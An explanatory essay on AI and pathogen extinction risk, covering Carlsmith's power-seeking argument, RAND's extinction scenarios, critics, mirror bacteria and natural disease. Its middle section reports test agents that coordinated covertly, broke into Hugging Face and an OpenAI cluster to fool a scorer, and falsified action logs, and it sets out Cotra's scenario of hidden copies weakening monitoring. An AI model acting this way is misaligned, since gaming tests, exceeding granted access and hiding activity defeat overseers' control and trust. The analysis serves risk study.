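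An unaligned AI could cause human extinction without hating people. It might kill people to stop them from threatening its plans or competing with it for resources. Or it might ruin the food, water, air or climate that people depend on and it does not.

### Multiplying the premises

Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises, each conditional on those before it, and asks how likely all six are to come true by 2070.

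| Premise | His probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
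| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Someone who now considers the first premise certain gets a total of 7.9 percent. Doubling the third premise's probability to 80 percent doubles the total to 10.3 percent, while cutting it to 10 percent lowers the total to 1.3 percent. The last premise can hardly raise the total because its probability is already 95 percent. The third and fifth premises have the most room to move in either direction, and most objections to the argument concern one of them.

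In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent. His note gave no new figures for the separate premises, but modest changes would be enough. For example, raising both the third and the fifth from 40 to 57 percent gives a total of 10.4 percent. When he originally tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood.

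The method is biased because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower its estimated probability. Six premises at 90 percent each give 53 percent, and ten give 35 percent. Carlsmith's three-premise version also gives about 5 percent, but he chose its numbers to agree with the first version, so it is not an independent check. Catastrophe could also arrive by a route that skips one of the premises, for which he would add a percentage point or two. He also warns that most of his friends and colleagues already worry about AI, which may have influenced his judgement in ways he cannot correct.

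### The stronger claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think figures like these are far too low. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that everyone on Earth will die if any group uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, meaning a system better than humans at practically every mental task.

Some researchers argue that because developers train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, the systems' preferences match the training only loosely. In a similar way, evolution favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, but people went on to invent calorie-free sweeteners. A superintelligence with similarly skewed preferences would prefer to use the planet's resources for things other than keeping humans alive. Engineers normally learn from failures, but here they would have to succeed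 at the first attempt, because methods that had worked on weaker systems would now have to work on one that could kill everybody if they failed.

In Carlsmith's terms, this sets every premise after the second close to 100 percent, which raises the overall probability to 52 percent. The translation is rough, because superintelligence is a more demanding condition than his three properties. Near-certainty is hard to reach this way, since four premises at 90 percent each still leave a one in three chance that at least one is false. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the premises are linked, because a system powerful enough to make one of them true would probably make the others true as well. That reply is fair about power but helps less with goals. The sweetener example illustrates how far a product of selection can stray from its target, but many such departures are harmless, and nobody has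 shown that all or nearly all would be fatal in a superintelligence.

### An opponent instead of a hazard

Even in the modest version of the argument, unaligned AI differs from the other dangers because it could actively resist efforts to stop it. Carlsmith compares it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but does not resist. A virus mutates, but blindly. It cannot study a quarantine, work out which guard would take a bribe, or wait until the vaccine factories have closed. An AI system with the properties he describes could hunt down survivors, adapt to each defence as people put it up, and follow a first attack with a second.

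Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' three layers of defence (prevention, response and resilience) would then all face the same opponent. A system that had got past prevention could already be undermining the response, and it could also look for ways to defeat resilience. This is why AI might easily go from causing a global catastrophe to causing extinction, which almost no disease could do. Deterrence might not work either. Carlsmith notes that an AI system may have no known location to retaliate against, may be immune to biological weapons, and may keep copies of itself in many places.

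People would have an advantage too, since they built the world's infrastructure for their own use. Power stations, chip factories and mines need human workers, so an AI system that killed those workers before it had replacements would soon lose its electricity.

### RAND's attempt to find a way

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examines whether an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. The study did not count the collapse of society as extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

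Nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. The population is too large and scattered for the explosions to kill everyone. Fires in the places with the most fuel would raise less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Many people would die, but some would probably survive and could rebuild the population.

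Pathogens came closer to being able to cause extinction. One that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually restore the species. But they concluded that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with a death rate near 100 percent, and that AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle was communities that would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. The AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

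The third scenario, climate change, produced the least expected result. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, less than the weight of plastic that factories make in a year, would leave no habitable place on Earth. These gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Speeding up ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. The AI system would have to arrange for the gases to be produced and keep international monitors from noticing.

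RAND's team identified four things an AI system would need in any of the scenarios: the aim of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its purpose for long enough, and the ability to keep going without human support. If it lacked even one, the attempt would fail. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He also thinks developers might unintentionally create a system with all four. The study supports the sceptics less than its tone suggests, because doubters tried to rule out the three scenarios and could not rule out two of them.

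The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the study puts events in the wrong order. Conquerors rarely kill the whole population before taking control. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, by the Observatory's figure. An AI system that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

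This reply removes some of RAND's obstacles but leaves others. A system in control of governments would not have to hide a chemical industry from inspectors, because they would answer to it. It would still need machines to replace its workers and a reason to kill. The Rotterdam comparison also assumes a lot, since the Dutch surrendered to an army already in their country and expected to live under occupation. People who believed that surrender meant death would have less reason to give in.

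### What AI systems have done so far

Evidence about what AI systems would want, a question RAND could set aside, has grown since Carlsmith wrote, and so has evidence about their capability. A few years ago, the only software tasks AI systems could finish on their own were ones that take a skilled person minutes. The best systems can now finish tasks that take a person many hours. Such work requires planning, so the trend makes Carlsmith's first premise more likely. The trend is weaker evidence of how well AI systems would do tasks without a clear test of success, such as running a company or an army.

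The most detailed evidence about goals comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are virtual computers cut off from the internet and, in these tests, from each other. It also gave the models weaker safeguards than its public products have, to see what they could do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

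The agents shared a service for installing software, and one of them found that it could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents used the service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, they used login details that others had left exposed on the internet, found previously unknown flaws in the company's software, and gained administrator access to several of its computing clusters. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

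METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the program that scored their exercises, so that they could fool it. Many had exercises with no solution, and they had already worked out how to reconstruct the flag without solving anything. But they inferred from a published paper that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so their scores would have been the same without the attack.

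Several steps of the argument appear here on a small scale. The agents pursued a passing score, while OpenAI wanted an honest attempt. To get that score, they collected passwords, access and allies, which are forms of power, though nobody had trained them to take over a network. Some knew they were going too far. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without permission. It paused, and then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

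No agent is known to have aimed to harm people or gain lasting control. Extinction requires a system that can survive without human support, and these agents depended entirely on computers that OpenAI could switch off. The company began to stop them on 19 July after a security alert, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face's servers began and more than two months after the first message between agents. An internal team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July had not learned of its significance.

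The evidence has gaps. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, used often unreliable AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, and knew that a small part of the activity was missing from their data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that finding the causes would require rerunning the models, interviewing staff and searching the training data. OpenAI attributes the incident to several causes, including training that had rewarded complex forms of cheating. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders have not yet been able to test it.

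Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a far more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026), she writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models, weaken the monitoring, and gain control of the company as staff handed over more of the work. Once governments and armies depended on the company's systems, the group could take power by force.

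One reader replied that a system trying very hard to finish its task may find deception useful without being rogue in any deeper sense. This suggests rewarding agents for giving up on impossible tasks as a preventive measure. It is less reassuring about the danger, because Carlsmith's argument already treats power as a means to some other goal. The doubtful part of Cotra's claim is "halfway", because the remaining steps, from a hidden group of programs to control over armies, differ in kind from those the agents took, and no incident has tested them.

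A warning like this also moves the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises in opposite directions. If it persuades a reader that safe systems are harder to build than they thought, and the third premise rises from 40 to 60 percent, the total rises from 5.1 to 7.7 percent. If it also frightens companies into better safeguards, and the fourth premise falls from 65 to 50 percent, the total falls back to 5.9 percent. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it has locked away the model chiefly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. How much the incident changes the risk depends on whether such caution lasts once it becomes expensive.

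### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that superintelligence will arrive suddenly in an unprepared world. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. A new method has to be turned into a product, and then organisations have to learn to use it, which takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. They expect this slow adoption to give people time to find and correct faults.

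They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a system does not gain control over hospitals or weapons just by being clever. Somebody has to give it that control, and will normally do so only after it has proved reliable in less important work. A system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to threaten humanity would have failed at that work long before. People can also limit what each system can access, monitor it, and use other AI systems to strengthen their defences. The argument mainly denies Carlsmith's fifth premise, because it holds that accidents may happen but will not grow into the loss of everything.

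The July incident is a problem for this view because the agents took access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them. They did so in a laboratory, where new models arrive long before their slow adoption begins. Competition could also shorten testing, if a company or an army feared that a rival would trust its systems sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to the first point at least. The agents got out through a shared service that was not built to keep its users apart, and better isolation is an ordinary engineering task. The two sides mainly disagree about whether ordinary engineering can keep up with systems that search for flaws as fast as these did.

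### Intelligence, motive and permanence

Ord's version of the argument relies heavily on intelligence, which leaves it open to a historical objection. His examples of individuals who gained enormous power, Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, were not the greatest minds of their time. They were good at plotting, oratory or war, and two of them took over states that already existed. Cooperation and accumulated knowledge have made humanity far more powerful over the past 10,000 years, while individual intelligence has barely changed. A machine without a body, however intelligent, might not inspire loyalty or fear.

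The simplest reply is to replace "intelligence" with whatever did make those people powerful. If it was skill at handling others, an AI system might learn that too, and it could practise on millions of people through a screen. As for cooperation, the agents of July 2026 divided up their work and assigned tasks to each other without anyone organising them. They also got in each other's way, so this is evidence that AI systems are getting better at cooperating, but not that they are already very good at it.

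The motive is also open to doubt. Ord describes a system that tries to get as much reward as possible and therefore resists any change to its goals. People mostly settle for what is good enough, follow habits and avoid risks, and an AI system might do the same, especially if engineers built it by copying a human brain. Carlsmith tries to avoid this objection by assuming only that a system makes plans for which power is useful, not that it maximises anything. But this weaker assumption gives less reason to expect a system to go to extremes, which brings the argument back to Thorstad's point.

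Finally, the goals of an AI system that had taken control might change, just as human values have varied enormously within the limits that evolution set. A bad regime therefore need not be permanent, which is some reason to doubt that every takeover would be an existential catastrophe. But a later change in goals would not help if everyone were already dead, and there is no particular reason to expect the new goals to be kinder to humans.

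A sceptic might give a 50 percent chance that AI surpasses people in practically everything within a century, and a 10 percent chance each to its being able to take over, having a reason to, and killing everyone or ruling permanently. Multiplying these gives 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. But this calculation treats ability and motive as independent. If AI systems run most of the economy by then, a motive shared by many of them could bring the ability with it. Raising the chance of ability, given motive, from 10 to 95 percent makes the total about 1 in 210. If a takeover would also almost certainly last, the total is 4.7 percent, close to Carlsmith's first estimate. Most of the gap between the sceptic and the worried comes from their judgements about whether motive would bring ability and whether a takeover would last, and neither side has much evidence for these.

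### Would a takeover kill everyone?

All of Carlsmith's premises could be true with billions of people still alive, because the fifth is about humanity losing power and the sixth is about it losing its long-term potential. Estimating the chance of extinction therefore also requires the probability that a takeover kills everyone. The first five premises give a 5.4 percent chance of takeover. If half of takeovers ended in extinction, the chance of extinction would be 2.7 percent, and if a tenth did, it would be about 0.5 percent.

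An AI system might spare people for several reasons. At first it would need their labour. Carlsmith raises the possibility that training might have removed any tendency to harm humans directly but left other, less obvious tendencies. The system might agree to share power if a war would destroy much of what it wanted. It might also care about people slightly, which could be enough, since if it controlled a planet's resources, keeping a few million people alive would use very little of them. Some writers hope that intelligent agents will find it in their interest to treat weaker ones well, but Carlsmith considers it unwise to depend on this when one side is far stronger.

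The reasons to expect extinction depend on what the system does with its power. Humans who built one AI system could build a rival, so the system might see even a few survivors as a threat if they kept their technology. If it covered the Earth with factories, it could make the planet too hot or too poisonous for people without deciding to kill them. A slight concern for humans might save them, but only if it were strong enough to make the system prevent this damage or provide shelters.

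An AI system whose control is secure has no need to hurry, and it may leave people alive for centuries because they do it no harm. But their survival would depend on the system, and if its plans changed, it could drive them extinct long after 2070 or 2100, when most of the forecasts end.

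## Whether a pathogen could kill everyone

To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to reach almost everyone by spreading alone, or leave too few survivors for the species to continue. All the evidence on whether one could is indirect, and the strongest is how long humans have already survived.

### What a long record of survival rules out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume that humans face the same small chance of natural extinction every year. If that yearly rate is μ, the chance of lasting at least t years is

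P = e^(−μt)

Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 200,000 years ago. Setting t to 200,000 and P to one in ten gives a μ of 2.3 divided by 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 per year. At any higher rate, humanity would have had less than a one in ten chance of lasting this long. Someone who wants much stronger grounds for ruling out a rate can set P to one in a million, which gives about 1 in 14,000 per year. Older starting points for the human record give lower limits:

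| Record of survival | Yearly rate at which survival had a 1 in 10 chance | Yearly rate at which it had a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (Moroccan fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The figure that writers on extinction often quote, 1 in 870,000, is the lowest of the six because it combines the longest record with the weakest standard of proof. It also counts the genus as the survivor, although several species within it died out. The one in ten describes how surprising humanity's survival would be at a given rate. It does not mean the true rate has a 10 percent chance of being higher, since that chance would also depend on what one believed about the rate before looking at the fossils.

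A deeper objection to estimating extinction risk from humanity's long survival is that nobody can observe the extinction of their own species. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, then every species that makes this estimate will have survived at least that long, even if nearly all the others died young. Its long survival is therefore not evidence that the risk is low.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test the objection with several models of how a species becomes able to study its own past. In the simplest, the ability arrives by chance, with the same probability every year, and the correction is small. However slowly the ability tends to arrive, the limit rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. An example shows why. If species typically lasted 1,000 years and the ability took a million years on average to arrive, the few species that gained it before dying out would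 have done so exceptionally early. A typical one would look back on about 1,000 years, whereas humans look back on 200,000.

The objection succeeds only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop, with practically no chance of coming early. At a yearly extinction rate of 1 in 10,000, a species would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Such a rate is believable only if an early start for science was even less likely. Archaeology suggests that an early start was more likely than that, since some people in Africa were using pigments and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Other species provide a further check, because their survival does not affect whether humans are here to study them. The highest fossil estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years,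 or 1 in 560,000 per year for each species, which is well below the limit from the Ethiopian fossils.

The limit covers all natural causes combined, including disease, but only disease as our ancestors encountered it, before air travel and modern medicine. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this, but show that anyone who claims natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the lowest limit is right. Nobody has measured how much these conditions have changed the risk, but an increase that large needs an explanation.

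### Species that disease has ended

Disease has very probably driven other species extinct, though not often. *Evidence for the role of infectious disease in species extinction and endangerment* (Smith, Sax and Lafferty, 2006) reports that disease was listed as a contributing cause for fewer than 4 percent of the 833 plant and animal species known to have died out since 1500. Among 2,852 critically endangered species, the share was below 8 percent.

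These shares are probably too low. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) points out that a pathogen is hard to identify once its host is extinct, and that disease often strikes a species already suffering from a more visible threat, such as deforestation. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* (MacPhee and Greenwood, 2013) concludes that biologists may have underestimated the role of disease in past extinctions. Even if the true share were several times higher, disease would remain a minor cause of extinction.

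The major exception is chytridiomycosis, a skin disease of amphibians. Traders in live amphibians spread the fungus that causes it from the Korean peninsula around the world over the last century. Zamudio Lab's *The Global Impact of Chytridiomycosis* (2019) summarises an international assessment that linked the disease to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of them presumed extinct. Heard, Smith and Ripp (2011), in *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, had already found that illness from the fungus was confirmed in only 14 percent of the species officially listed as at risk from it. Lambert and Womack (2020) called the data and methods behind the figure of 501 deficient, but Scheele, Garner and colleagues (2020) defended the figure in *Response to Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”*. The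 exact number hardly matters for the question of human extinction, because even if only one in ten of the presumed extinctions held up, a single pathogen would still have wiped out nine species.

Among mammals, the best evidence that disease can cause extinction comes from two rat species that lived only on Christmas Island, which covers 135 square kilometres in the Indian Ocean. Visitors in 1887 described the rats as abundant. In 1899 a ship apparently brought black rats, and soon afterwards people saw sick native rats crawling along the footpaths. By 1908 both native species were gone. A parasitologist of the time suspected a trypanosome, a single-celled blood parasite that fleas on the black rats could have carried.

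A century later Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, looked for the parasite's DNA in 21 museum specimens. They found it in six of the 18 rats collected after the ship's arrival, including two of the native species *Rattus macleari*, and in none of the three collected before. This fits the parasitologist's theory but doesn't prove it. The three early specimens all belong to the other native species, and even if a third of the rats had carried the parasite before the ship arrived, there would be about a 30 percent chance of finding none in three specimens. Black rats might also have eaten or outcompeted the native rats, although Wyatt and colleagues note that they have lived alongside another rat species on several Pacific islands without wiping it out. The island's native shrew, which probably could not catch the parasite, was still alive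 in 1985.

Cases like these are rare because a disease that needs living hosts usually disappears before they do. As hosts die, the survivors meet less often, and below some density each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average. McCallum and colleagues describe several ways a disease can still drive its host extinct. A second host that tolerates the infection can keep spreading it to the vulnerable species as that species declines, as black rats may have done on Christmas Island and as tadpoles and hardier frogs do with the chytrid fungus. Some pathogens survive for long periods outside any host. Others spread through sex or insects, so transmission depends less on how crowded the hosts are. A population that is already small can also lose its last members by chance. The last survivors of one Polynesian snail species died of an infection in London Zoo, after other causes had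 eliminated the species in the wild.

Most of the ways disease can drive a species extinct are unlikely to apply to humans. More than eight billion people live across every continent and climate, while the frogs that suffered most from disease lived in small ranges. But people share some diseases with animals. Influenza circulates in birds and plague in rodents, and neither would vanish if the human population collapsed. An animal host therefore removes one of the main protections of a large and scattered species, though the animals would still have to bring the disease to every surviving group.

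The closest human parallel is the epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas, which hit some peoples harder than average. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites losses of 86 percent among the Massachusett, 95 percent among the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98 percent among the Western Abenaki, all in north-eastern North America. Several diseases arrived at once, and nobody had immunity to any of them. Even worldwide, losses this high would fall short of extinction.

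### How many people one epidemic would miss

Epidemiologists have a simple equation for the share of a population that an unchecked epidemic eventually infects. Its only input is R0, the average number of people an infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. If R0 is below 1, an outbreak dies out. If it is 3, one case leads to three, then nine, and so on, with the spread slowing as fewer people remain uninfected.

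Let z be the share of people who catch the disease at some point. Over the whole epidemic, the average person will then have been exposed R0 × z times. If exposures fall at random, some people have many and some have none, and the chance of having none is e^(−R0 z). Those who were never exposed are also the people who never caught the disease, whose share is 1 − z. Hence

z = 1 − e^(−R0 z)

For an R0 of 3, the equation gives an infected share, z, of about 94 percent, so about 490 million people in a world of 8.2 billion would escape infection. For an R0 of 10, about 370,000 would. The equation doesn't include fatality, so these people would survive the epidemic even if everyone infected died. The epidemic stops because the remaining people are too few and too far apart to sustain it, as a wildlife disease does when its host becomes scarce.

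The number of people who escape infection falls steeply at high values of R0. Textbooks usually give measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, an R0 of 12 to 18, and an R0 of 15 would leave only about 2,500 of 8.2 billion people uninfected. But this equation assumes that anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else, so those people escape only by luck. The real world offers much better ways to escape.

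The equation leaves out the fact that people do not mix at random, so isolated communities might never be exposed to the disease. It also leaves out people with inborn resistance and assumes that everyone behaves as usual during a deadly outbreak. People changed their behaviour in early 2020, and Thorstad cites an estimate that simple measures such as keeping people apart may have cut Covid-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February. A disease that killed everyone it infected would presumably frighten people more, as long as they noticed it in time.

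Other omissions make the result too optimistic. The equation describes a single wave, but a disease with an animal host could return. If the 490 million survivors of the first example gathered in towns, resumed their old habits and met a second disease that was equally contagious and always fatal, about 29 million would remain. The survivors of any wave would also lack most of the doctors, farmers and engineers they had relied on. A few thousand people scattered around the world might never find one another.

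The equation also makes the less obvious assumption that contacts become rarer as people die. If the living kept meeting as many other living people as before, however few were left, a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave nobody alive whenever R0 was above 1. Ecologists make this point about diseases whose spread does not depend on crowding. A handful of people in Patagonia probably could not keep meeting as many others as before, but the survivors in a town could. The equation therefore gives less reason for confidence than the fact that humanity lives in thousands of separate places and a pathogen has to be carried to each of them.

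### Why a designed pathogen might be worse

Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host often gets in the way of spreading. A virus that puts its victim in bed within hours reaches fewer new people than one that leaves the victim well enough to go to work. Biologists therefore expect many diseases to settle at an intermediate level of harm. Exceptions are common, because a death does little to hinder a pathogen that has already spread to new hosts, but no natural process favours pathogens for wiping out their host species.

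A person who wanted to cause the greatest possible harm could try to make a pathogen more harmful than natural selection would. Millett and Snyder-Beattie observe that no existing disease combines the worst known levels of contagiousness, deadliness and resistance to treatment, but they think advances in biotechnology might allow someone to combine such traits. Separate diseases have already reached an extreme in one respect each. Rabies kills almost everyone who falls ill without treatment, and the 1918 influenza reached nearly every human community.

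That claim is about what may become possible, and sceptics can fairly reply that the extremes may occur separately for a reason. The parts of an organism depend on one another, so a change that improves one trait can worsen another. In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2012, a Dutch laboratory obtained a strain of bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. The original virus had killed roughly 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, yet none of the ferrets that caught the new strain through the air died. One experiment cannot show that pathogens always become less deadly as they become more contagious, but it does show that a new strain cannot be assumed to combine the contagiousness of one strain with the deadliness of another.

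States have tried to make pathogens more dangerous than they are in nature. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed about 9,000 scientists, who worked on making diseases more harmful and harder to treat. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state has attempted a weapon that could threaten the whole species. But they worry that a government might one day build one on the logic of nuclear deterrence, in which each side protects itself by being able to destroy the other.

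### Three estimates that disagree

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the chance that biotechnology ends humanity in three different ways, because there is no record of such an event. They offered the results as rough guesses at the order of magnitude.

For their first method, they took their upper figure, 2 percent, from the 2008 Oxford survey, whose answers they call highly subjective and probably unreliable.

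Their second estimate starts from laboratory accidents. In a risk assessment, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a yearly chance of 0.002 to 0.1 percent that American research on potential pandemic pathogens would accidentally start a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016 to 0.8 percent per year. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, which gives a yearly risk of between 1 in 62.5 million and 1 in 1.25 million.

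The result depends almost entirely on the last step, which has no evidence behind it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the 1 in 10,000 as "somewhat arbitrary" and as deliberately very cautious. The result would have been a hundred times higher if they had chosen 1 in 100, and zero if they had thought that no laboratory accident could kill everyone.

The third estimate uses a regularity in the number of people that attacks and wars kill. Small attacks are common and large ones rare, and the ratio between them stays about the same at every scale. For attacks with biological and chemical weapons, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times less likely. Stretching this pattern to 5 billion deaths gives

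(5,000,000,000)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

as the share of attacks that would be so large. With one attack a year, and a 10 percent chance that a disaster on this scale goes on to cause extinction, the risk is about 1 in 700,000 per year. A similar calculation for wars, with a new war every two years and biological weapons responsible for a tenth of the very largest, gives 1 in 2 million.

| Method | Chance per century | Where the result comes from |
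|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05 to 2 percent | Opinions at one conference |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | 0.00016 to 0.008 percent | A guess that 1 pandemic in 10,000 is existential |
| Pattern of deaths in attacks and wars | 0.005 to 0.014 percent | Stretching the pattern far beyond the recorded attacks |

The highest figure in the table is 12,500 times the lowest. The third method takes no account of biology, though it looks the most objective. Its pattern would give a probability even for an attack that killed 50 billion people, which is more than the world's population, so it must stop holding above some death toll. The data cannot show where, because the attacks in it killed at most a few thousand people.

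Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard the two lower estimates as conservative because they rely on the past and leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, the spread of technology that would let many more people make advanced weapons. They also argue that so much uncertainty should worry people. If a calculation puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the true risk is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000. That argument is sound, but it applies to any danger, including ones nobody takes seriously, so it requires some independent reason to think the high figure is possible.

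### Mirror bacteria

One such reason is mirror bacteria, a hazard that few people had heard of before 2024. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from a right-handed sugar. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. It could not evolve from existing bacteria, and nobody has made one.

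In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024), Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so many of their defences might not respond to mirror bacteria. The viruses and microscopic predators that limit ordinary bacteria would probably fail against them too. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply in soil and water and cause fatal infections in people and many kinds of plants and animals. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself before she changed her mind. The group thought that making a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away and would require a lot of money and several technical advances.

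Such an organism would overcome most of what protects a large, scattered species. It would not need people to infect one another, so the R0 calculation would no longer apply. It would have many hosts and could also live outside them, the combination that made the chytrid fungus so destructive. Isolated communities would be safe only until it reached their surroundings, and crop losses could kill people who had avoided or survived infection.

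The evidence about mirror bacteria is still thin, because it has to come from mirror versions of single molecules and from people and animals that lack particular immune defences. Most of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria eat would be in the wrong form for a mirror bacterium, though some are the same in both forms. Parts of the immune system do not depend on molecular handedness, and some existing drugs probably would not either. How far these facts would limit the damage is unknown, and it is safest not to build the organism to find out. Adamala and her colleagues said that the danger could be unprecedented, but did not claim to have shown that everyone would die.

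Evolution had no path to mirror bacteria, so they weaken one common argument against biological extinction, that everything possible has already arisen over billions of years of evolution. They add less to the case for expecting extinction soon, because a terrorist could not make one with any existing technology, and scientists recognised the hazard long before anyone could create it.

### The sceptics' case

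Thorstad, who also criticised the theorems about power-seeking AI, is the most persistent critic of high estimates. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) examines whether each of Ord's arguments about pathogens in *The Precipice* supports the figure of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. He argues that most experts in biosecurity and public health doubt the risk is anywhere near that high, and that the burden of proof therefore lies with Ord.

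Thorstad finds that Ord relies mainly on undisputed facts, such as the escape of pathogens from laboratories, including very secure ones. These escapes are a good reason to fear another pandemic like that of 1918, but that pandemic did not threaten the species. The long assessment of laboratory risks that the American government commissioned in 2014 modelled up to 80 million deaths and did not mention extinction. Ord also describes the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme and its stockpiles, but Thorstad quotes an expert who concluded that twenty years of work had not produced a weapon that would change the outcome of even one battle. Thorstad also asks why a state that wanted a deterrent would choose a disease over nuclear weapons, which it can aim.

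Ord argues that cheaper biotechnology lets more people misuse it. Thorstad responds by citing specialists who expect any real terrorist attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than in the popular scenarios. He also disputes the standard example of people who want to kill everyone, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Ord writes that the cult sought the end of humanity, as do Millett and Snyder-Beattie, but Thorstad says that the research on the cult shows this to be false. He adds that even if the cult did have this aim, that would not show it was capable of achieving it.

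Ord mentions the pattern of deaths in past attacks as a reason for concern. But the highest published estimate from that pattern, the 0.014 percent per century in the table above, is about 240 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30. Ord's figure also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation, but this could hardly account for the whole gap. Thorstad thinks Millett and Snyder-Beattie have little support even for their own lower numbers.

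Thorstad is just as doubtful about Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. Ord concedes that the fossil record makes outright extinction unlikely, so most of this risk has to come from a collapse of civilisation without recovery. Thorstad finds no argument that such a collapse is that likely. He writes that nobody believes that one of 10,000 Covid-19 pandemics would have ended civilisation.

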